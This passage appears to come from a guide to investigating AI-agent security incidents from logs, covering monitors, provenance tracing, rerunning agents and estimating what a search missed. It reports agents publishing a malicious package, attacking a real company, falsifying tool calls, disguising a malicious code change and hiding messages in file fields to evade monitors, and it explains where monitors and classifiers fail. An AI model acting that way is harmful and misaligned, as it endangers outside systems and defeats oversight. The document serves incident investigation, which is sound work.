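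An investigator should therefore have a model read each transcript twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once without it, and follow up whatever either reading flags. If the model flags a transcript only when the reasoning is left out, the agent's reasoning may have persuaded it not to raise a concern. A flag that appears only when the reasoning is included may mean the agent understood something that its actions don't show. Anthropic's evidence for this comes from one monitor and three incidents, so the percentages may be very different elsewhere. But two readings cost at most about twice as much as one, and the extra expense is small compared with the harm of missing a break-in.

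A transcript with the reasoning removed still contains some of the agent's own descriptions of its actions. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent proposed a malicious code change under the title "Draft: CI diagnostics", which made it look like a routine test. That title is part of the tool call, so it has to stay in the transcript. Whoever writes the criterion can at least instruct the model to treat such descriptions as claims and check them against what the code did.

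### Borrowed opinions and invented evidence

Any text in a log can influence the model that reads it. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of METR's reading at OpenAI, often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript. Sol's write-up of the disguised code change didn't make clear that the agent had been malicious and deceptive. When METR had a second AI agent review the case, it suggested that Sol might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

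Some errors were simpler. One of METR's AI agents reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Another left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Requiring agents to quote the transcript helps with claims about a single event, but it doesn't catch a false comparison between two collections or a wrong total. To check those, the investigator needs the program or query that produced the result.

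METR also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis, although it saw no specific case. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Dubois and colleagues note that models sometimes favour their own output, or that of similar models, when they grade it. It would be wise to have at least one model from another developer read a sample of the transcripts, although both models could still make the same error.

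### Details lost in long transcripts

Models read long transcripts less reliably than short ones. *StepShield* (2026) tested how early different detectors could catch an agent breaking its rules. A language model scored 0.71 on runs of 3 to 8 steps and 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20. Its score rose from 0.52 when it saw only the current step to 0.59 when it also saw the five steps before it, then fell to 0.55 when it saw all the earlier steps. All of these runs were far shorter than the Mythos 5 transcript, which has more than 1,800 actions.

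Splitting transcripts into shorter pieces can help, but the model can still miss cases. METR searched the OpenAI transcripts one section at a time, and its search for falsified tool calls still missed several, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. METR thinks this was mainly because much of the falsification took place in complicated background processes, which the model had trouble following. Manglik and colleagues list transcripts of a million tokens as an open problem, because a reader has to connect events that are far apart.

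A second search with a different aim can find what the first one missed. METR ran one search for agents that communicated outside the main message board and another for agents that tried to delete or change messages. The second search found agents communicating by hiding text in the descriptive fields of stored files, a method the first search had missed.

### Stopping too soon

Some scanners stop reading a transcript once they find a match. Dubois and colleagues recommend this to save computing, and it works well for counting how many transcripts contain a refusal, but it's a poor choice for investigating an incident. In the Mythos 5 transcript, the model began trying to register email accounts for its attack at about action 85, but it didn't publish the malicious package that real machines installed until about action 1,400. A scanner that stopped at the first suspicious action would have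 flagged the transcript but missed the most serious part of the attack.

An AI agent that runs its own search can also stop before it has covered the collection. In the Insights Generator, the coordinating agent decides when it has enough findings to write the report. When Manglik and colleagues limited each round of analysis to $10 or $25 on a set of long transcripts, the agent sent out scouts but not the investigators that test proposed patterns against the whole collection. It first used investigators at $50, and without a limit the system spent about $174 a round. A user who sets a low budget may therefore get a well-written report based on only a sample of the transcripts.

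Clear instructions can make an agent more persistent. When METR traced messages back to their authors, it told its AI agent to search every transcript exhaustively and to try other methods if the first attempt failed. A program that calls the model once for each transcript is even safer, because the program controls how many transcripts the model reads. The investigator can compare the number of verdicts with the number of transcripts in the search scope, and rerun the scan on any transcripts without a verdict.

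## How is the course of an incident reconstructed from the logs?

Once a search has found relevant records, an investigator has to work out the order of events, which actions depended on which, and why the agent acted as it did. In a new invented example, two agents, in sessions A and B, work on the same project, and config/prod.env again holds the live passwords.

| Time | Record | Session | Action |
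|---|---|---|---|
| 14:01 | a1 | A | reads issue 12, a bug report from a member of the public |
| 14:02 | a2 | A | runs debug.sh, which reads config/prod.env and writes debug.log |
| 14:04 | b1 | B | reads config/prod.env |
| 14:05 | b2 | B | runs pack.sh, which reads debug.log and writes bundle.zip |
| 14:06 | b3 | B | uploads bundle.zip to an outside address |

Later, a stranger logs in to the project's database with one of the passwords.

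### Putting the events in order

The database log records the stranger's login at 14:05, a minute before the upload. If that time is right, the password leaked some other way. But the two logs come from different machines, whose clocks may not be in sync.

The investigator can check this by finding an event that appears in both logs. Suppose agent A queried the database earlier that day. In the agent log, the query left at 13:50:10 and the answer came back at 13:50:12. In the database log, the query arrived at 13:47:11. The query must have arrived between the two times in the agent log, so the database's clock was 3 minutes slow, to within a second. The login therefore happened at about 14:08, after the upload. Clocks drift, so a shared event close in time to the incident gives the best correction.

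Some of the order doesn't depend on clocks. If b2 read text that a2 wrote, a2 came first, whatever the timestamps.

Linking sessions is easy when the logging software gives related events a shared identifier. When several agents share work, the software also has to record the messages and handoffs between them. Wang and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of logging from recording each agent's own calls. Without identifiers, the investigator has to link sessions by matching distinctive contents, such as a file's hash or an account name. In the four runs that attacked the same company, Claude Opus 4.7 found users such as "ctf@example.com" already in the company's system. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them. Searching the other transcripts for the request that created such an account might show which run created it.

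A timeline also needs to include events that no agent caused. Anthropic's internal research model began looking for other targets after its assigned machine stopped responding. The test environment had automatically shut that machine down at its 24-hour time limit. The model's actions show only that it found the machine unresponsive at about action 486.

It also helps to mark what the model could see at each point, because software may compact the context during long runs, replacing earlier text with shorter text. This happened twice in the Mythos 5 incident, at about actions 870 and 1,690, and the model's answers about its situation changed abruptly after the second. An investigator shouldn't assume that a model at action 1,400 still had the full text of what it read at action 80.

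### Tracing data backwards

A timeline doesn't show which actions used which data. For this, the investigator can draw a provenance graph, which links actions to data much as AgentTrails does. Each link, or edge, has a type that states how its two ends are related, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026). Three types are enough for the invented case:

- **Read:** a2 and b1 read config/prod.env, b2 read debug.log, and a1 read issue 12.
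- **Produced:** a2 produced debug.log, and b2 produced bundle.zip.
- **Passed to:** b3 passed bundle.zip to the outside address.

The investigator starts at the upload and works backwards. The agent uploaded bundle.zip, which b2 made from debug.log, and a2 made debug.log after reading config/prod.env. The passwords could therefore have left through a log file from a different session. The investigator then opens debug.log, or a saved copy, to check whether the passwords are in it, because a program can read a file without copying its contents.

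No recorded edge leads from b1 to bundle.zip. On the timeline alone, b1 still looks much more suspicious, because agent B read the password file two minutes before it uploaded something. An investigator who blamed b1 might bar agent B from the file and leave debug.sh writing passwords into a log that other agents package and send out. Wu and colleagues note that, in agent logs generally, neighbouring calls may be unrelated, and a later call may depend on something from many steps earlier.

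The missing edge doesn't fully rule out b1's involvement. Everything an agent reads becomes part of the model's input and can affect what it does next, so agent B could have typed a password it had read into its next command. The investigator should check whether the command in b2, or anything in bundle.zip, contains text that could only have come from b1.

The role of issue 12 is harder to establish. The graph can show that agent A read the issue before running debug.sh, but not whether the issue persuaded the agent to run the script or the agent was going to run it anyway.

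### Finding the decisive step by reading

Researchers have tested how well language models can read the transcript of a failed task and identify the step that caused the failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call a mistake decisive if correcting it, with all earlier steps unchanged, would turn the failure into a success. If a run has several such mistakes, they choose the earliest. The decisive step may come well before anything visibly goes wrong, as *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) points out.

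Methods for locating the source of a failure in the logs performed poorly in 2025. Zhang and colleagues tested them on Who&When, a set of 184 failures by teams of agents. The best methods identified the agent responsible 53.5% of the time and the step where it went wrong only 14.2% of the time. In the shorter runs, GPT-4o did worse than random guessing at identifying the step when given the whole log at once.

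Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, among others. The best scores for naming the exact step were 52.4% on short runs, which averaged nine steps, and 39.3% on long runs, which averaged 29. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 28 long runs, where 39.3% would be eleven correct answers, so small differences between models mean little.

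Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did a much larger test in *SearchAuditor*. They collected 1,243 failed runs in which agents had searched the web for an answer, with an average of 73 messages each. In their system, a model reviews each run three times, once as a whole, once working backwards from requirements that the answer didn't meet, and once going forward step by step. The model then rereads the evidence around each suspected step and decides between them.

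With GPT-5.5, this system named the exact step in 44.9% of runs and a step within the human annotator's accepted range in 58.7%. It named an acceptable step, identified the right type of cause and proposed a fully adequate repair in 32.3%. On a subset of 300 runs, it named the exact step in 49.0%, compared with 44.3% when a majority vote replaced the final rereading. When reviewers disagree, an investigator should therefore reread the records instead of counting votes.

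These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Liang and colleagues kept only failures that a person could explain from the transcript, and one person labelled each run after seeing a model's suggestions. The three experts who annotated Who&When were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and according to *DeFA* (2026), some runs in a later version of the test have several acceptable answers.

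Incidents also differ from failed tasks in that a single decisive step may explain very little. For example, Mythos 5 decided to publish its malicious package by about action 69 and succeeded more than 1,300 actions later, and it could have stopped at any point in between.

### Testing a diagnosis by running the agent again

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses no human labels. A model reads a failed run in a simulated back office, picks a step and proposes a different action. The software restores the office to its state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times. It also does five runs with the agent's original action, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without help.

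repair score = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

If the agent succeeds in four of five runs with the new action and one of five with the original, the score is 60 percentage points. Across 62 failures, the best of 13 models averaged 51.3 points, although the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. There were five failures that no model repaired. A successful repair shows a point where a different action could still have saved the run, which may be later than the original mistake.

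Liang and colleagues also tested their diagnoses by resuming failed runs. Advice from SearchAuditor, inserted at the step it had identified, fixed 17.4% of one model's failures. A general hint to think again at the same step fixed 5.6%, and restarting from scratch fixed 9.4%.

### Changing the evidence

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that an investigator can't tell from a finished transcript whether something caused the agent's behaviour or merely occurred alongside it. Finding out requires changing the suspected cause and running the agent again. Repeating the whole task is a poor way to do this, since later steps may change for unrelated reasons, as *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) notes. It is better to keep everything before the suspected cause, change only that, and run the agent from there.

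In the invented case, the investigator could restore session A to the point just after a1 and let the agent choose its next action 50 times, then do the same another 50 times with issue 12 replaced by an ordinary bug report of the same length. If the agent ran debug.sh 40 times with the original issue and twice with the substitute, the original issue led it to run the script. If it ran the script 40 times with the original and 38 times with the substitute, it would probably have run the script without the original issue.

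Anthropic used this method on three of its incidents. Its researchers edited the transcripts, had the same model continue from a chosen action, and used a language model to classify the continuations.

| Model and point | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to publishing the package | Signs that the internet was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of samples, up from about 11%, but acted outside the test environment about as often as before (45%) |
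| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was on the live internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route; in 22% of samples it looked for a simulated way to do so |
| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | None | It acted against the company's system in 69% of samples |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
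| Internal research model, on recognising a real company | None | It stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of samples |
| Internal research model | A fictitious company name | It never stopped |

The cause of Opus 4.7's attacks would be hard to find by reading the transcript. The model noted there that the company was real but also treated it as part of the exercise, so either idea might have led to its actions. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, while a notice forbidding access cut the attacks sharply. The model's assumption that it had permission therefore seems to have mattered more than whether it thought the company was real.

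A transcript records one outcome but can't show how likely that outcome was. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its most recent model, an internal research model, had stopped once it recognised a real target. The log was correct, but when researchers reran the model from the same point, it carried on in about 19 out of 20 samples.

### What re-running can't reproduce

Many of these samples were short because Anthropic let the other models take only one further turn when it tested them at the key decision points. A model that holds back for one turn may resume the attack on the next. Another Anthropic experiment shows how quickly this can happen: Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of samples when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

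The act of editing a transcript can also affect the result. Inserting a statement that the environment was real into the internal research model's reasoning made it stop every time. But even a neutral insertion raised the rate of stopping from 5.5% to 14%, so the interruption itself may account for some of the effect. The rest of the transcript still contains the model's earlier attacks, which may encourage it to continue. If the investigator is testing a newer model, those earlier actions came from a different model.

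The outside world is often impossible to restore. The package registry had removed Mythos 5's package, and nobody could responsibly attack the same companies again. For longer samples, Anthropic had a Claude model invent the results of the tool calls. Similarly, *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for finding and repairing failed steps, has a language model predict the outcome of web-browsing tasks, though it re-executes programming and arithmetic tasks. Such a prediction is much weaker evidence than a real result. Anthropic also built complete simulations of the incidents, but a model would be right to conclude that nothing in them is real.

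Even a test environment that the investigator controls may not restore properly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always behaved alike, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. Before testing any changes, an investigator should therefore continue a restored run unchanged and compare it with the log, because copies can match one another without matching the original.

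### Anthropic's claim about what its models believed

In its July report, Anthropic wrote that Claude "believed everything it initially encountered was part of the simulation". The company judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the main fault lay in the test set-up, which gave the models a false belief that they then acted on.

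In September, Anthropic withdrew that account, which had relied on the models' own statements. It said its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It now attributed the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and it called both misalignment.

Part of the new evidence came from pausing the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to publishing the package, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By action 250 it did so in about 15%, although it had kept seeing signs of a real network. It also acknowledged possible harm more often when told that its answers were private (27%, compared with 13% otherwise), which makes the answers poor evidence of what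 it believed.

The September assessment doesn't establish the opposite, that Mythos 5 knew the internet was real and lied. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and describes its analyses of the model's internal activity as only weakly suggestive. The edited transcripts also fit more than one explanation. Mythos 5 ignored strong hints but mostly stopped when a line of output stated plainly that the host was real. It may have cared little whether its targets were real until it had no doubt, or it may have found the hints unconvincing.

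### Separating actions from reasons

| Statement about Mythos 5 | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| It published a malicious package | Tool calls, their results, and the machines that installed the package | Established |
| It wrote that it was in a simulation | Its chain of thought | Established |
| Hints that the internet was real would not have stopped it | Edited transcripts | Supported, for the points and edits tested |
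| It believed that it was in a simulation | Its own statements, which it sometimes contradicted | Unsettled |

Claims about what an agent did also need care, because a command log includes failed attempts as well as successes, and the agent may have falsified some entries, as METR found at OpenAI. On 10 September, Anthropic corrected two details of its assessment. The internal research model had tried to get into several neighbouring systems but had entered only one, and the registry had removed the malicious package in less than an hour, not about 90 minutes.

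An incident report can word its claims so that what an agent wrote and did is kept separate from why it did it. Anyone can check "Mythos 5 wrote that the internet was simulated and then published the package" against the transcript. "Mythos 5 published the package because it believed the internet was simulated" adds a cause that the transcript can't prove.

The model's reasons also explain only part of an incident. Ezell and colleagues list the circumstances of a run as a separate group of causes, and logs are often better evidence of these than of the model's reasons. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's test software prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times. Anthropic hasn't re-run that incident, but it gave the internal research model a working command for ending an impossible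 task. That model gave up within four turns in every sample that continued from the point where it found its target dead.

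## How can an investigator estimate what a search missed?

People who search a large collection are poor judges of how much they have missed. In a classic study, *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) tested how well two defence lawyers in a large lawsuit could find evidence among nearly 40,000 documents using STAIRS, IBM's full-text search software. Paralegals turned the lawyers' requests into queries and revised them until the lawyer stated in writing that the results were satisfactory, meaning that the lawyer believed they included more than 75% of the relevant documents. Across the 40 requests measured, the searches found an average of 20% of the relevant documents, with a range from 2.8% to 78.7%.

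The lawyers could measure the precision of their searches but not the recall. On average, 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, so the searches looked successful. The documents they missed used different words than the queries did. A query for "accident" missed letters in which the people responsible wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". For another request, the searchers used three key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more that led to relevant documents.

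To measure recall, Blair and Maron had to find relevant documents that the lawyers had not seen. Blair (1996) explains in *STAIRS Redux* that a random sample of the whole collection turned up none. This is unsurprising, since most requests had only 100 to 200 relevant documents among 40,000. Blair and Maron therefore concentrated their sampling on near misses, such as documents that contained only three of the four terms a query required. The lawyers judged these documents without knowing that their search results had not included them. The samples covered only part of the collection, so true recall may have been even lower than 20%.

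Salton (1986), the study's most prominent critic, accepted its measurements. His *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* argued that 20% recall at 75% precision was normal, even good, for a narrow search, and that broader queries could find more. On Medlars, a medical database of over 700,000 documents, searches that accepted 20% precision reached 89% recall. He also noted that Blair and Maron had tested no other system, so they couldn't show that human indexing would have done better. These are fair objections to their conclusions about software, but they don't change the finding that the lawyers were confident and wrong by a factor of almost four, though that finding rests on only two lawyers.

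### Sampling and stopping in legal review

Lawyers can check a large document review by sampling the documents it left unread. They call the relevant share of those documents "elusion" (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021, *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*). Elusion can be low even when the review found only a small share of all the relevant documents, which is to say its recall was low. If 1% of 100,000 unread documents are relevant, the review missed 1,000. Its recall is about 98% if it found 50,000 relevant documents, but only about 9% if it found 100.

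Much of the research is about when to stop reading. A common method is to estimate recall after each batch and stop as soon as the estimate reaches the target. Lewis and colleagues show that reviewers who do this stop too early on average, because every check is another chance for the estimate to be too high by luck. In their example, every document is relevant, the target is 50%, and the reviewers use a random sample to estimate recall. With a sample of ten, they stop when they reach the fifth sampled document, and their average recall is only about 45%. Reviewers can avoid this by choosing a stopping rule in advance that allows for the error. Parties to lawsuits have faced sanctions for missing their stated targets.

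Anyone tuning a scanner can make the same mistake. If 3% of the sessions the scanner leaves unflagged are relevant, a random sample of 100 unflagged sessions has about a 5% chance of containing no relevant ones. An investigator who adjusts the scanner and draws a new sample, up to five times, has about a 22% chance of getting a sample with no relevant sessions even if the adjustments achieve nothing.

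*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes that sampling is too expensive in many settings. Reviewers then often rely on rules of thumb, such as stopping when more effort turns up few new documents. But a drop in new documents may only mean that the ones that are easy to find have run out. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) proposes choosing when to stop based on the decision that the search will inform. By that reasoning, an investigator should search longer if missing a transcript could mean a victim isn't warned.

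### Reading a sample of the unflagged transcripts

However carefully investigators read the flagged transcripts, they can't learn from them how many relevant ones the search missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* by comparing two logs with identical flagged transcripts. None of the unflagged transcripts is relevant in the first log, and all of them are in the second. An investigator who reads only the flagged transcripts can't tell the two logs apart.

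The investigator therefore has to read some of the unflagged transcripts. If a share p of them is relevant, a random sample of n contains no relevant transcript with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an investigator reads a random sample of n unflagged transcripts and finds none that are relevant, up to about 3/n of all the unflagged transcripts could still be relevant, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean transcripts, for example, the upper limit is about 1%. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. If the true share were above 3/n, fewer than one sample in 20 would contain no relevant transcripts.

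In Anthropic's September scan, the first stage flagged 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts, which left 471.8 million that Claude did not review. Clean random samples of those would give these bounds:

| Clean transcripts in the sample | Largest share missed | Largest number missed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 4.7 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 472,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 47,200 |
| 1.4 million | 0.0002% | about 1,000 |

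Anthropic mentions no such sample in its summary of the scan. The figure of 472,000 is the upper limit that 3,000 clean transcripts would set on their own for what the scan missed, and there is good reason to expect far fewer. The first stage looked for IP addresses and web addresses, and an agent can hardly attack an outside system without one appearing somewhere in its transcript. But the address could be missing if, say, it was in a script whose contents the log didn't record. A sample would help test the assumption that an address would appear.

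A language model could read 1.4 million transcripts, which is too many for people. Claude had already reviewed 9.2 million, so this would have added only about 15%. However, the bound is weaker if the reader overlooks relevant transcripts. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the investigator has to divide the bound by the smallest share of relevant items that the reader can be relied on to recognise. If that share is a half and the reader finds nothing in a sample of 1.4 million, the bound is 2,000 missed transcripts instead of 1,000.

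They also prove that choosing the sample more cleverly can't avoid most of this work. Without assumptions about where the misses are, any valid method of ruling out m or more misses among N unflagged items requires reading a number of items roughly proportional to N ÷ m.

A sample with no misses can therefore be much weaker evidence than it looks. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of tests for language models, kept 14,767 papers after screening more than a million. It then checked 200 of the 980,323 papers in the largest discarded group and found none that belonged in the survey. By the rule of three, that group could contain up to about 14,700 such papers, almost as many as the survey kept, so on that evidence alone recall could be as low as 50%. The paper presents the zero only as a sample result.

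An investigator can still estimate the most a search could have missed when the sample contains relevant items. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a search leaves out 70,000 sentences and the investigator reads a sample of 300 of them. At 97.5% confidence, the search missed at most 853 relevant sentences if the sample contains none, 1,287 if it contains one and 1,668 if it contains two.

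### Testing the search on known cases

Anthropic's September scan found all four incidents that the company already knew about. Suppose a search has recall R, meaning it finds a share R of all relevant cases, and the four are a random sample of those cases. The probability of finding all four is R⁴, which equals 5% when R is 0.05^(1/4), or about 47%. Finding four out of four therefore gives a 95% confidence lower bound on recall of only about 47%. The bound would be 74% for ten out of ten and 95% for 59 out of 59.

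The four incidents involved seven runs, but counting each run separately would exaggerate the evidence because four of the runs attacked the same company. A search that finds one of those four will probably find the others.

Even 47% is too high, because the four incidents were not a random sample. Somebody had already found them, so they are probably easier to find than most. They had also shaped the search, since all four involved unexpected internet access and Anthropic built the first stage to look for signs of it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's method requires that cases used to design a search not also be used to certify it. An investigator can hold back some known cases until the search is final, but can't hold back many when there are only four.

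Known cases are more useful for exposing faults than for estimating how much a search will miss. Anthropic replayed three of its incidents to the classifier that blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code's automatic mode. The classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests that this last run looked unusually like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the classifier is instructed not to block. The company can work on that weakness, but the three results are too far apart to predict how the classifier would do on the next incident.

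### How false alarms lead to misses

Seven incident runs in 9.2 million is about one in 1.3 million. If Claude wrongly flagged 0.1% of the transcripts it reviewed, it would raise about 9,200 false alarms, or more than 1,300 for each real one even if it also flagged all seven incident runs. A person spending five minutes on each false alarm would need about 770 hours to read them all. The 0.1% rate is only an illustration, since Anthropic's summary doesn't give the number of alarms.

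A team with thousands of alarms will be tempted to make the scanner less sensitive or to skim the results, and either can make it miss a real incident. The investigator should sample what each stage discarded, including the transcripts that the model cleared and the alarms that people dismissed. Losses compound across stages. If each of three stages keeps 90% of the relevant transcripts that reach it, the whole search finds only about 73% of them.

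A sample of a given size gives a tighter upper bound on the number of misses at later stages, where fewer transcripts remain. If a sample of 3,000 from the roughly 9.2 million transcripts that Claude cleared contained no misses, the upper bound for the whole group would be about 9,200.

### Sampling by risk

An investigator can sample more heavily where a miss is more likely or would do more harm. Suppose 2 million of Anthropic's unflagged transcripts came from hacking exercises. If the investigator sampled 3,000 of them and found no misses, the upper bound on misses in that group would be about 2,000. The other 469.8 million transcripts would need their own sample, and if 3,000 of those also contained no misses, the upper bound on the total would still be in the hundreds of thousands.

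An investigator can also choose the groups badly. If "low-risk" had meant machines believed to have no internet connection, that group would have contained all four of Anthropic's incidents.

An investigator can also use near misses like Blair and Maron's to choose groups. Suppose a query matches sessions with a shell command, a mention of a settings file and a request to an outside address. The investigator can sample the sessions that meet exactly two of these conditions. If many of them are relevant, the query is too narrow.

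### Planting test cases

With planted cases, an investigator can test a search on many more examples than a handful of real incidents. A colleague could stage 60 harmless versions of an incident, using passwords that don't work, and mix their transcripts into a copy of the log so that the real record stays unchanged. If the search finds all 60, the investigator can be 95% confident that its recall for cases like these is at least 95%.

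The people who write the search must not see the planted cases beforehand. The colleague should also vary the tools, file names and wording in those cases. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a similar test with reworded or misspelt texts, and warn that its guarantee covers only the kinds of variation the tester chose. Real incidents may differ from the planted ones in ways nobody thought of.

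### Comparing two searches

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. The method is called capture-recapture, and it also works with two searches of the same log:

estimated total = found by A × found by B ÷ found by both

Suppose search A finds 20 relevant transcripts, search B finds 15, and 12 transcripts appear in both. B found 12 of A's 20, or 60%. If B also found 60% of all the relevant transcripts, the total is 15 ÷ 0.6 = 25. Together the searches found 23 different transcripts, so they missed about two.

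The estimate assumes that B is no more likely to find a transcript that A found than one that A missed. In practice, some transcripts are easier than others for every method to find, so the results overlap more than the estimate assumes and the estimate is too low. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), four ways of screening research papers all rejected the same 209 records. A later run with GPT-5.4 kept 13 of them, and two of those turned out to deserve a full reading.

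The formula is also nearly useless with very small numbers. Anthropic's July search found three incidents, and its September scan found those three and one more. The estimated total is 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, which would mean the two searches missed nothing. But the two searches covered different sets of transcripts, and Anthropic knew about all four incidents before the September scan.

A second search can be worth running even when the formula isn't worth using. Salton quotes an estimate that two people who search the same database for the same question may have only 40% of their results in common.

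### Checking against outside signals

A separate record of the same events is often the best check, because it doesn't depend on finding the right transcripts. METR used the agents' message board this way at OpenAI, and in its final check it could attribute all but one of 100 randomly sampled messages. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with almost 5% of all messages coming from agents whose transcripts METR did not have.

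An investigator can also use network logs to estimate what a search missed. They can list every connection from the test machines to an outside address, find the transcript behind each one and check whether the search flagged it. This works best when the machines should have no outside connections.

Sampling, planted cases and paired searches can't reveal anything about transcripts outside the search's scope, such as the set that Anthropic's July search left out. An outside signal can point to a transcript that was left out, but only if the agent's actions showed up in that signal.

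### Reporting that a search found nothing

"No incidents found" could describe a thorough search or a broken one. To tell which, a reader needs to know the scope, the queries, how the investigators tested their method, and how much it could still have missed. An invented report by a company that looked for agents sending passwords to outside addresses might include these statements:

| What to state | Example |
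|---|---|
| Scope | The search covered all 200,000 sessions in the central store from March to June. Twelve machines with the agent installed sent no records in that period. |
| Queries | A language model read every session against the attached criterion and flagged 400. It gave no usable answer for another 31. |
| Result | People read all 431 of those sessions and found no case. |
| Tests of the method | The model flagged all 60 planted cases, which the authors of the criterion had not seen. |
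| Bound | People read a random 3,000 of the other 199,569 sessions and found no case. At 95% confidence, the search missed at most about 200, if the readers recognised every case. |

*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), which covers the use of language models to screen research papers, recommends reporting similar detail: complete counts of correct and incorrect decisions, confidence intervals with the method used to calculate them, and the number of invalid answers.

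A good report also works out what the possible misses would change. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research on software testing, checked 207 records that a model had excluded and found one mistake. This projects to about nine missed records among the 1,860 exclusions that nobody checked, with a 95% range of roughly 0 to 50. The review estimates that nine missed records would add about four studies, which could at worst turn one of its narrow majorities into a minority. Likewise, if as many as 200 sessions could have leaked the passwords of the company in the example, it should change them even though the search found nothing.
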